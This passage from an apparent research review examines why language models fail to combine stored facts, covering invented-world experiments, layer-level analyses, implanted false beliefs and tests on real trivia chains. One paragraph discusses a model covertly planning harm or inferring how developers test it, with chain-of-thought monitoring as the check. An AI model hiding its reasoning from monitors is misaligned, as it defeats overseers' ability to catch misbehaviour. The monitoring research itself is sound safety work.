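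The first two conditions differ both in where the facts are and in the names they use, because the facts in the prompt have invented names and the facts in memory have real ones. The third condition helps to separate these effects by adding facts with real names to the prompt, which raised six-hop scores from 2–6% to 36–71%. The invented names therefore didn't create the prompt's advantage. They may have made it look smaller, since scores from the prompt were much higher with real names than with invented ones.

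The reason real names helped is less clear. The model may have used facts stored in its weights to fill in a link it missed in the text, or real names may be easier to follow. Gu and colleagues found no such benefit when they supplied every document for questions that joined two to four facts. The benefit may appear only when a chain of facts is near the limit of what a model can handle.

Detkov and colleagues also found that models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Their prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, each with about three neighbours. The same three models named a neighbour of a given point correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time, and one three steps away 12% to 24%. By a rough calculation, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time for two steps and 25% for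 three, so the models did no better than guessing at three steps. Twelve other models showed the same pattern.

This task is harder than finding the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Each point has several connections instead of one labelled relation, so there are more paths to explore. The word "exactly" also rules out any point directly connected to the starting point, so the model has to find a candidate and then check it against the list of neighbours. Both tests count as two hops, but scores were 100% on one and 9% to 40% on the other, so the number of hops alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

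### Chains with written steps

If models fail because they can't carry the bridge entity from one fact to the next internally, writing that entity down should help with facts they have never used in a chain. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, using a world of 32 people and 32 relations. Each pairing of a person with a relation leads to one person, which makes 1,024 facts. For example, Nevaeh Tristan Kay's assessor is Jesse Alexis McCann, and McCann's trainer is Delaney Emma Chadwick.

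Huang and colleagues trained a 12-million-parameter model from scratch on two kinds of text: statements of single facts, and questions with step-by-step answers, such as who the trainer of Kay's assessor is. All 1,024 facts appeared as single statements, but the researchers left some of them out of the worked examples. They then tested the model on new questions that each required at least one of those facts.

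In every setting, some mixture of the two kinds of text gave better results on these questions than either kind alone. A model trained only on worked examples makes errors because it has never seen the withheld facts, while one trained only on single statements has seen all the facts but has never seen a question. A model trained on both could use a fact in a chain even when it had seen that fact only in a single statement, though accuracy fell as Huang and colleagues withheld more facts.

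This is a better result than Karmim and colleagues got for held-out people, and a likely reason is that the model writes out its steps. Once it has written "Jesse Alexis McCann's trainer is", it only has to complete a sentence like those in its training text. But the experiments also differ in how much the model saw of the people involved. Huang and colleagues withheld particular facts, so these people could still appear in worked examples through their other relations, whereas Karmim and colleagues kept held-out people out of combined text altogether.

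Huang and colleagues also worked out the best mixture for a much simplified network. Suppose the chains have L steps and the experimenter withholds a share q of the facts from the worked examples. As the world grows, the best weight for single facts in training approaches

$$\beta=\frac{1}{2-z+\sqrt{z^2-z+1}},\qquad z=L(1-q)$$

With half the facts withheld, this gives a 50% share of single facts for two-step chains and about 58% for four-step chains. Huang and colleagues suggest that longer chains need more single facts because long worked examples use up more of a fixed training budget, leaving less for covering all the facts. Results from the trained models mostly matched the prediction, and the best share of single facts was larger for four-step questions than for shorter ones.

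An experimenter who tries only one mixture could therefore mistake a poor choice of training text for a model's inability to combine facts. Karmim and colleagues used a single mixture in each setting, but their two-hop scores for held-out people were so low, even with only biographies in pretraining, that a different ratio probably wouldn't have raised them much.

### Causes and interventions

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a 2026 benchmark, uses invented causes and effects instead of chains of relations. In each world, arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop, and each effect is true or false depending on its causes. The researchers turned observations from each world into text, fine-tuned language models on it, and tested them on simple predictions, on associations and on interventions.

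An example shows why interventions need a different kind of reasoning. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or if someone presses a test button, and each of these has an independent 10% chance of happening. The alarm then sounds 19% of the time. Hearing it is evidence of smoke, but forcing it to sound by rewiring it is not:

$$P(\text{smoke}\mid \text{alarm})=\frac{0.10}{0.19}\approx 0.53,\qquad P(\text{smoke}\mid do(\text{alarm}))=0.10$$

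Both answers follow from the same facts about smoke, buttons and alarms. A model could state all these facts correctly and still answer 53% for the rewired alarm because it treated an intervention as an observation. This error doesn't involve a missing bridge entity, so a test of only two-hop questions would not reveal it.

The models learned individual mechanisms, like the one that controls the alarm. They could also cope with a change in how often things happened if the training data included some examples of it. But they struggled to combine mechanisms into new causal chains, to handle scenarios with a new structure, and to transfer what they learned from one task to another. The researchers conclude that the models absorb local facts about causes without forming an accurate model of the whole world.

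The trouble with new chains resembles the failure with held-out people, but ignorance is harder to rule out because the models had to infer each mechanism from examples, and a wrong rule can fit every example. If nobody pressed the test button in the training data, the rule "the alarm sounds when there is smoke" predicts every case correctly but fails when a question involves the button. An experimenter can check for this by asking what the alarm does under each combination of its causes, which takes only four questions for two true-or-false causes.

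## Whether a failed combination is a failure of knowledge or of inference

When a model answers two single-fact questions correctly but fails the question that combines them, the error counts here as faulty inference. This assumes that the model can access both facts when it needs them, which questions alone cannot establish. Several groups have therefore trained small networks on invented facts and examined which parts of the network handle each fact.

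These networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer passes its input up through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Within a single pass, a higher layer cannot send a result back to a lower one. If only the lower layers can look up a fact, the network cannot look it up after the input has passed through them.

### Four kinds of two-hop question

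Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity and each relation was a single meaningless symbol. In the training data, 5% of the facts, here called isolated, appeared only on their own. The other 95%, here called practised, also appeared in 273,600 combinations. Each combination gave an entity, two relations and the final answer, but not the bridge entity.

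All the test questions were new combinations:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost zero |

The network could use an isolated fact as the first step of a combination but not as the second, even after 3.5 million training steps. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* and showed that it applies to individual facts. When they used certain facts only as the first step in the training combinations, their network failed questions that needed those facts as the second step, but its other answers were unaffected.

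This pattern fits the results with invented people. Questions about the fictional couples of Balesni and colleagues and the held-out people of Karmim and colleagues all required a second fact that training had presented only on its own. Scala's link to Martin Odersky, by contrast, had probably appeared in combinations during pretraining. A familiar bridge entity doesn't seem to be enough. In Zhang and colleagues' world, each entity had 20 outgoing facts, on average 19 of them practised, and the network still failed on the remaining one.

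### Inside the eight layers

Suppose the question is "Mira Quist, spouse, birthplace" and the answer is Pellick. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to see how the network reaches that answer. This method applies the final output step to the network's internal state at one layer and one symbol, which shows what symbol the network would produce if it stopped there. In the example, the state at "spouse" produces Tam Brask by layer 5, and the state at "birthplace" starts to produce Pellick at layer 6. So the lower five layers seem to find the bridge entity and the upper three the answer.

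Even when a bridge entity is readable, the network may not use it. In Ye and colleagues' network, the logit lens could already find 92% of the bridge entities from practised facts while the network was still only memorising its training combinations.

Patching is a stronger test because it changes the computation. The researcher replaces an internal state with one recorded from a different input, then checks the network's answer. Zhang and colleagues replaced the state for Tam Brask with one from another fact that leads to him, such as who Ilse Corrow's pupil is. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network still answered correctly, so the state had come to represent Tam Brask whichever fact led to him. Replacing the state with random noise sharply lowered accuracy, which confirms that the upper layers depend on that state.

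Patches began to work in the same order as the test results improved. Those from practised facts worked first, as the network learned to combine such facts, and those from isolated facts worked later, as it learned to start a combination from one.

Ye and colleagues explain why the first fact is easier. The single fact and the two-hop question both begin "Mira Quist, spouse", and the network processes symbols from left to right, so its internal state at "spouse" is identical in both. Learning the fact on its own therefore trains the same state the combination needs. They call this success illusory because it depends on the overlap. That seems too harsh, since the network correctly answers new questions it could not have memorised, but the overlap does explain why the second fact is harder.

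When the network answers "Tam Brask, birthplace" on its own, the lower layers have retrieved Pellick by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn that state into an output, and Zhang and colleagues found that they do so by an almost perfectly linear transformation. Blocking the upper three layers from reading the entity's name hardly affected single-fact answers, but blocking them from reading the bridge entity's position in two-hop questions reduced accuracy to nearly zero. A two-hop question therefore requires the upper layers to get from Tam Brask to Pellick, which learning the isolated fact never requires them to do.

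### Two readings of the same failure

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure "does not stem from missing knowledge". On their reading, the network has both facts but lacks the skill to join them, because its upper layers have learned to output answers and not to reason from a bridge entity.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, had attributed the same kind of failure to ignorance. They argued that the network can combine facts but lacks the second fact at the point where it needs it, because isolated facts are "simply not stored in the upper layers".

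The two groups largely agree about what the layers do, so their dispute is partly about what it means to have a fact, but their readings also suggest different predictions. A general skill should carry over to facts on which the network never practised it, while a missing copy of a fact has to be supplied separately for each fact. The results of Ye and colleagues favour the second prediction, since their network combined practised facts well and failed only on those they had kept out of the second position in a combination.

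### Grokking and the second copy

Wang and colleagues trained a similar network in a similar world. It fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it could answer at most 9.2% of new combinations of practised facts. With roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. Improvement long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking, and researchers first saw it in small algorithmic tasks. The network's accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

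Wang and colleagues explain grokking by how much the network has to store. In a world like Zhang and colleagues', a network that memorises everything must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 combined answers, or 313,600 items. A network that joins facts needs the 40,000 facts in its lower layers and a second copy of up to 38,000 practised facts in its upper layers, at most 78,000 items. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less, and Wang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made grokking happen sooner. But no training combination ends on an isolated fact, so copying isolated facts to the upper layers would not reduce the network's training error.

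*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) qualifies this history. It reports that networks follow the same path through their layers on practised facts before and after grokking, and that a network can grok without acquiring a general method for joining facts. On this account, grokking mostly fits memorised facts into an existing structure. This is compatible with the ignorance reading, in which placing the facts is also the slow part.

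Wang and colleagues' other task is better evidence for that reading. They trained a network to compare two entities, for example by age. It learned to look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in higher layers, and it succeeded with isolated facts. So a network can reason with facts that it has never used in an inference, if it needs them in the layers where it stores them.

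Measurements of storage point the same way. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* starts from an earlier finding that a well-trained transformer stores about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. The researchers trained networks on invented people with 17 randomly assigned relations to one another. With N people and R relations, the relations take up

$$NR\log_2 N,\qquad 2NR\log_2 N\qquad\text{or}\qquad NR^2\log_2 N$$

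bits, depending on whether the network learns each fact once, learns it twice, or memorises every two-hop answer separately. For 100,000 people, that is about 280, 560 or 4,800 bits per person.

They then worked out how much information networks of different sizes must have stored under each assumption. When the networks had to answer immediately, the assumption that they learned each fact twice gave the estimate closest to 2 bits per parameter.

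This evidence is indirect, and the measurements were rough. The networks stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter even when they learned single facts, and deeper networks gave less consistent results. An error of a fifth in the capacity estimate matters less when the alternatives differ by a factor of two or more. A bigger difficulty is that these networks also failed when the first fact was isolated, a case that Zhang and colleagues' network could handle. Classifiers trained to find the bridge entity in the internal states also did no better on networks that could combine facts than on networks that had memorised the answers.

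### Repairing the failure

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair their network by retraining only layers 6 to 8. For every isolated fact, they fed these layers the internal states for the entity and the relation, such as Tam Brask and "birthplace", and trained them to produce the answer. They added no combinations that contained an isolated fact. Accuracy on questions that end on an isolated fact rose substantially after less than an hour of this training. The original run took 263 hours.

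They take this as confirmation that the upper layers had been unable to reason from these facts. But the retraining covered the same facts on which the test questions ended, so it also supplied the copies that would have been missing if the failure were due to ignorance. Retraining on half of the isolated facts and testing the other half would distinguish the two explanations.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, from October 2026, comes close to this test by changing only the training data. The researchers added a second version of every fact with a placeholder symbol in front of it, which put the relation where the second relation appears in a two-hop question. In a world of 200 entities, the network learned to answer all combinations of isolated facts, though it had seen none of those combinations in training. In a world of 2,000 entities, it had improved but not reached full accuracy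 when training ended.

They then removed parts of the new data:

- With placeholder versions of only some isolated facts, the network succeeded on only some of the combinations in the small world and none in the large one.
- With placeholder versions of the isolated facts but not the practised ones, it failed on combinations of isolated facts.
- With all the placeholder versions but no combinations in training, it could not combine even practised facts.

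The partial success suggests that the network needs each fact in the right form, as the ignorance reading predicts. The other two results show that the network also has to learn from examples how to join facts, and that the isolated facts have to share a format with the facts in those examples. The study measures accuracy but doesn't locate the facts inside the network, so the placeholder may have worked without creating copies in the upper layers.

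### Using the same layers twice

Another remedy is a looped network, which sends its results through the same layers again, so that a fact learned once is available for both hops. Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, and the network slowly learned to combine isolated facts. Using the same design, Zhang and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on questions with a practised first fact and an isolated second one, and 84% when both were isolated. An appendix gives about 60% when both were isolated, apparently from a different run. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that such networks could answer questions with more hops than any in training if they ran more passes.

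Looping doesn't settle the dispute, because shared weights make both the facts and the method of looking them up available to the second hop. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that fits neither reading. A looped network learned the facts of two separate worlds but was trained on combinations from only one. It recalled every individual fact in one pass, yet it correctly answered only 8.3% of two-hop questions about the other world. Its training included only two combinations per practised fact, compared with about seven in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which may be why looping helped less.

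After the first pass, the logit lens assigned the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1. But the internal state only loosely resembled the network's embedding of that entity, the list of numbers that represents the entity's symbol as input. When Fu and colleagues mixed the state with that embedding in roughly equal parts and let the second pass continue, accuracy rose to nearly 100% without any change to the weights. The network therefore had the second fact and could already look it up, but the bridge entity had arrived in a form that the lookup couldn't use.

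By the definitions used here, that is a recall failure, because the weights contain the fact but the model doesn't retrieve it when asked the combined question. The same label fits the failure of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network, which stores the isolated fact in its lower layers but needs it in the upper ones. The upper layers lack the fact, but calling the whole network ignorant is misleading because it answers the single-fact question correctly.

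Some evidence suggests that large pretrained models have the same problem. Biran and colleagues took an internal state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and let the model continue. This could correct up to 66% of the two-hop questions that a model had answered wrongly. The figure is an upper limit because it counts a question as corrected if any choice of layers works, and trying many choices makes a correct answer by chance more likely. Still, it suggests that these models often had the second fact but found the bridge entity too late to use it.

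### Losing the answer while keeping the facts

In most of these experiments, the network learned to predict only the last symbol of each fact or combination, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters, using two worlds like those of Fu and colleagues. In the world with no combinations in its training data, an ordinary transformer, a looped one and DiscoLoop, Fu and colleagues' improved design, each answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions correctly.

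Zhang and Chen therefore built a looped network that feeds the bridge entity into the second pass as an embedding. When they trained it to predict only answers, its accuracy reached 99% and stayed there. When they trained it to predict every token, accuracy peaked at 78% on average over six runs and fell to 49% by the end. Final scores ranged from 14% to 86%.

At the end of training, the network still answered every single-fact question about that world correctly, and in nearly all runs it found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. Inserting the correct bridge entity by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points, so accuracy was lost mainly in the second hop. A missing copy of the facts in the upper layers can't explain this, because both passes use the same weights.

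Most of the decline happened before the network's last processing step, and those errors could still be failures to recall the second fact. But the last step also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Late in ordinary next-token training, it did this to between 5% and 57% of the answers that had been correct, depending on the run. These errors are better described as faulty inference than as failed recall, because the network had already reached the right answer.

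Zhang and Chen don't know why training on every token has this effect. To narrow down the cause, they replaced the unpredictable tokens in the training sentences with idealised probabilities. The decline remained, but it disappeared when they also stopped training the network to predict any token except the answer in two-hop sentences. The practised world showed no such loss, so the network may gradually learn a second hop that works only for entities it has seen as bridges.

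A tester would measure a compositionality gap of about 22% if training stopped at the average peak, but 51% if it ran to the end. Single-fact questions would not reveal the decline, because the network still answers them perfectly.

### What written steps change

Chain of thought helps under either explanation. If the network can't join facts internally, written steps remove the need to. If the upper layers lack the second fact, writing "Tam Brask" feeds the name back through the lower layers, which can look up his birthplace. The written name also enters as an ordinary embedding, the form that Fu and colleagues had to restore by hand.

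A higher score with written steps therefore can't show which reading is right, but storage measurements are more informative. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, networks that wrote out their steps stored more information than they could have if they had to learn every fact twice, and nearly as much as learning each fact once would allow. The ignorance reading predicts this saving, because a network that writes out its steps can use the same lower layers for both hops. If networks that answer immediately lacked only a skill, it would be unclear why writing out steps halves the storage needed.

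Answering in written steps still requires some separate learning. The networks in that study could always use a second fact that was missing from their training combinations, but they never correctly answered questions about a starting person who was missing from those combinations, even though they had learned that person's facts from single questions. The researchers suggest that the networks had also learned which names usually appear at each point in a written answer, and that this tendency competed with the rule for answering.

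## How far results from invented worlds apply to real knowledge

An experiment with invented facts can show why a particular model failed a particular test. Concluding that models handle real knowledge the same way takes a second argument, which rests on four premises:

1. Models store invented facts as they store real ones.
2. The invented text resembles real text in the ways that matter.
3. Small or briefly trained models behave like large ones.
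4. The inference tested is the inference that models use in practice.

Therefore, what the experiment finds about invented facts also holds for real knowledge.

A diagnosis can be right about the model in the experiment and still not apply to real knowledge. The extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it is its external validity. There is reason to doubt the external validity of results on reasoning done without writing out the steps, because recent models do this much better with real facts than the experiments on invented ones would suggest.

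### Unwritten reasoning about real facts

Greenblatt's test, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, uses questions that chain facts through whole numbers. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. (Rubidium is element 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won in 1937.) A three-hop question takes the age at which Pushkin died, finds the US state that was that number to join the union, and asks for its state flower. (Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.)

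The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4 and 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4, from 2023. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

The Gemini and Opus figures come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added as filler after the question. The filler contains no information about the problem, but it gives the model more tokens over which to process the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

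Greenblatt wrote the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first, so the questions are answerable. But that check covers only one model. GPT-4 may have known fewer of the facts, which would explain part of its low score.

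The Gemini result could also be inflated because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. To limit this, Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the score at a little under 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions support this low estimate, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

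### Sources of the difference

When models learned two invented facts separately, those tested by Balesni and colleagues stayed at chance, and those in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* correctly answered 1% or 2% of questions about held-out people. These results differ from Gemini's 60% on real facts in the model used as well as the type of fact. The gap is much smaller between models of a similar generation. GPT-4o was at chance on invented facts, and GPT-4 got only 9.7% on real ones, perhaps partly by guessing. None of these studies made the most important comparison, which would be to teach invented facts to a model as capable as Gemini 3 Pro.

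Scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because real facts have some advantage even within the same model. Llama 3 8B failed when both facts were invented but scored about 20% when the second fact was real.

One likely advantage of real facts is that they are repeated in varied contexts. Rubidium's atomic number appears in tables, textbooks and quizzes, whereas Balesni and colleagues gave each fact about their fictional couples in 30 wordings of a question and answer. Greenblatt's test gave mixed evidence. On questions chosen for better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. This set also kept only two kinds of final step, naming an element or a state, so the kind of question may have mattered more than how well known the facts were.

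Exposure could also help with the mismatch that Fu and colleagues found in a looped network, where the bridge entity arrived in a form that the next lookup couldn't use. Balesni and colleagues suspect the same problem in their own models. Training on thousands of documents that contain a name might make its two forms more alike, although Balesni and colleagues did not test this.

Shared documents and memorised answers explain less here than for questions about celebrities, because few documents are likely to discuss both rubidium and Roger Martin du Gard.

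### Whether models believe what they are taught

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether implanted facts behave like ordinary knowledge. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many varied documents that treat an invented claim as true. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents, including articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity.

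They looked for three signs of belief:

- **Generality.** A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied the implanted facts in such tasks, except for the most absurd ones.
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. Most beliefs survived this, and also survived a debate with another model.
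- **Internal representation.** They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. On most subjects, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false.

The less plausible claims did not hold up consistently. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. They may have partly detected style, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. They also seem to have relied partly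 on how normal a statement was.

This supports the first premise for facts like Mira Quist's marriage, which contradict nothing the model knows. WikiProfile also supports it, since it found that strong models fail to recall many real facts they have stored. But Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, and they found that varied documents produced much better generalisation than paraphrases of one description. Most experiments on combining facts use a few dozen wordings at most, so a fact taught in 30 similar sentences may be a poor imitation of a real one even when the model can state it perfectly.

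The tests of generality also let the model write at length. They show that it can use an implanted fact in written reasoning, as the experiments with fictional couples had already shown. The tests do not establish whether it can combine two implanted facts without writing out the steps.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They counted a response as a success only if it used the fact without naming the prompt as its source. Training on documents about 10,000 facts raised the success rate from 9% to 86% on simple questions about other facts. The main exception was facts about events after the model's original training, which it kept attributing to the prompt because it had no earlier knowledge of them.

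An invented world supplied in the prompt tests how a model uses a document. The results are directly relevant to retrieval-augmented generation but less informative about knowledge stored in the model's weights.

Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, with one invented fact per model, made models worse at telling real entities from fictional ones. They tested this by asking the models whether things such as Hogwarts or an invented mineral were real. Training invented facts into a model may therefore change how it treats the real knowledge that the experiment is meant to explain.

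### Coherent futures

Real facts are connected, so changing one in isolation can produce nonsense. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. A model then has no good answer when asked which countries are likely to win the next European football championship. If it answers badly, the cause may be the contradiction rather than poor reasoning.

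Counting the Wikipedia pages that mention both the subject of an altered fact and its original value gives a measure of how common this problem is. In MQuAKE-CF, a test built from altered facts, 38% of these pairs appeared together on at least 1,000 pages. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on altered facts whose originals were this well documented, it answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly.

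Their alternative, ParallelEvents, has 41 networks of invented events from 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup, with 24,530 entities. A language model generated the events, patterned on real ones in Wikidata, and people checked them all and edited about 35% of the entities. A typhoon's wind speed has to match its severity, and no two disasters can strike the same place at once. Only 0.4% of the pairs appear together on 1,000 or more Wikipedia pages.

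The questions cover single facts, chains averaging about three hops, and consequences that no fact states, such as an event's effect on the economy. After the researchers supplied 542 facts, the best methods that put facts in the prompt got about 91% of single-fact questions right but only 33% of those about consequences. The models declined to answer 44% of the questions about consequences, so weak reasoning may not fully explain the low score. Zheng and colleagues did better with their own training method, SYNAPSE, which raised Llama's overall accuracy from 63% to 74%. SYNAPSE teaches the facts and also rewards the model for answering instead of declining, so part of its advantage comes from the model answering more often.

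ParallelEvents is closer to real text than 100,000 biographies with randomly drawn attributes. When attributes are random, a person's other attributes can't help a model recover a forgotten birthplace. Real facts provide evidence for one another, and Zheng and colleagues preserve some of these connections. This makes diagnosis harder, because a model may answer correctly by inferring a fact from related ones instead of recalling it. The imitation is also incomplete. Zheng and colleagues trained their models on between 6 and 15 articles per event, whereas a real World Cup produces an enormous number of reports, many of them repetitive and some wrong.

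### Small networks and newer models

Some findings hold across a wide range of models. The reversal curse appears in small networks trained from scratch and in GPT-4, and Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were at least as deep in larger models. The ability to reason without written steps has changed much more across models.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) measures the ability to answer without reasoning first in 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks. Its measure is the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time under this condition. That time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Some of the tasks test factual recall, and Claude estimated many of the human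 times, so the trend is not a pure measure of reasoning. But if the trend is about right, the ability has grown roughly fourfold since a result from two years ago.

Later in 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, running each at least 20 times per model. One group of questions has the same ending and progressively longer beginnings. The ending takes the inventor whose name a capital's airport bears, counts the letters in the surname, and asks for the element with that atomic number. The table shows how often each model was right:

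| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra almost certainly knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, but its score still fell from 62% to 20% when it had to supply that fact itself. The length of the chain is therefore a better explanation for the drop than ignorance. The low scores are harder to interpret because most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model could guess the element about one time in six.

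Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three. The question set is small and informal, but the gap is large, and memorised answers are unlikely because the questions are new.

Subramani suspects that the improvement comes from Astra's looped design. That would fit the experiments in which small looped networks could use a fact in the second hop after learning it only in isolation. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, and the two models probably differ in many other ways. If Subramani is right, the experiments on small networks revealed what limits large models, even though they predicted large models' scores poorly.

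### Trivia chains and ordinary reasoning

The fourth premise is weakest for tests that forbid written steps. Most people who ask a language model a hard question let it reason in writing, and the models that could not combine facts about fictional couples without written steps mostly could with them. Failing to answer immediately is therefore weak evidence of how a model performs when it can reason in writing.

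Even when models answer immediately, their accuracy depends on the form of the problem. Greenblatt found that models were better at adding several separately recalled numbers than at following a chain with the same number of facts. When the prompt included tables of every possible value at each step, and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

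Balesni and colleagues warn against using trivia to judge whether a model could plan something harmful without writing the plan down. A model working out how its developers are testing it might have the relevant facts in its prompt, or know them far better than it knows the winner of an obscure prize. Greenblatt also expects such facts to be more closely associated with each other than the unrelated facts combined in a multi-step trivia question. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend giving models whole tasks and checking whether a monitor that reads their reasoning catches misbehaviour.

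### Training on invented worlds

The most favourable evidence for invented worlds comes from training models on them. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (March 2026) trained small models on questions about fictional worlds and then tested them on questions about the real world. One set of 10,000 questions came from PhantomWiki, with all 25 articles of a world in the prompt. Three other sets contained arithmetic stories, family trees, and puzzles about who is lying. The models were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer.

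The researchers then gave the models 500 questions from each of five existing tests, with the necessary passages and some irrelevant ones in the prompt. After training on PhantomWiki, Qwen3-0.6B's F1 scores rose by 56% to 131%. These gains are large, though they are relative to low starting scores, such as 0.14 on MuSiQue. The model's written reasoning also contained more of the correct intermediate answers, although the training had never rewarded those.

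Worked solutions taught much less that carried over. The table gives results for models trained on the arithmetic stories, as accuracy on new stories and F1 on HotpotQA, a test built from Wikipedia:

| Model | Test | Before training | Copying worked solutions | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | New stories | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | New stories | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
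| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

To check whether the models had only learned to format their answers, the researchers trained some with a reward for format alone. This hardly changed Qwen3-0.6B's scores. The researchers conclude that all the improvement in the Qwen3 models came from learning to combine facts. This conclusion is convincing for Qwen3-0.6B but too strong for Qwen3-1.7B, whose HotpotQA score rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with the format reward alone. The same reward raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 0.02 to 0.43.

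The gains were also less consistent in two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, although the researchers had to train these with worse settings because of memory limits. Training on real questions worked better than training on invented ones.

The study shows that a skill learned in an invented world can help with real text. It doesn't show that models fail for the same reasons in both settings. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on an invented test, 90 of them because it combines facts badly. On a real test it also makes 100 errors, but only 20 have that cause, and the other 80 come from missing facts. If training halves the errors caused by combining facts badly, the totals fall to 55 and 90. The skill has transferred, even though combining facts badly caused most of the errors only on the invented test.

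Training on the puzzles about liars also raised scores on real questions, but an inability to detect liars probably wasn't why models had been getting HotpotQA wrong. The training may have taught a broader skill, such as checking each step against the text. And since the prompt always contained the necessary facts, the gains don't show why models fail to combine facts from memory.

### False successes and false failures

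Balesni and colleagues warn of both false successes, where a model answers correctly without using the ability being tested, and false failures, where a model has the ability but gives a wrong answer or none. Tests that use real facts tend to produce false successes because they leave more room for shortcuts, while tests that use invented facts tend to produce false failures because they can put a model in an unnatural situation.

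Greenblatt gives an example of the first. The question "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" appears to need two hops, from the number to Andrew Johnson and from Johnson to the date. But writers so often introduce Johnson as the 17th president that a model may process the phrase as another name for him, which leaves only one hop. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are like this, and a model answers 90% of one-hop questions and 10% of true two-hop questions. It will answer 27 of the 30 and 7 of the other 70 correctly, so its score will be 34%, more than three times its accuracy on true two-hop questions.

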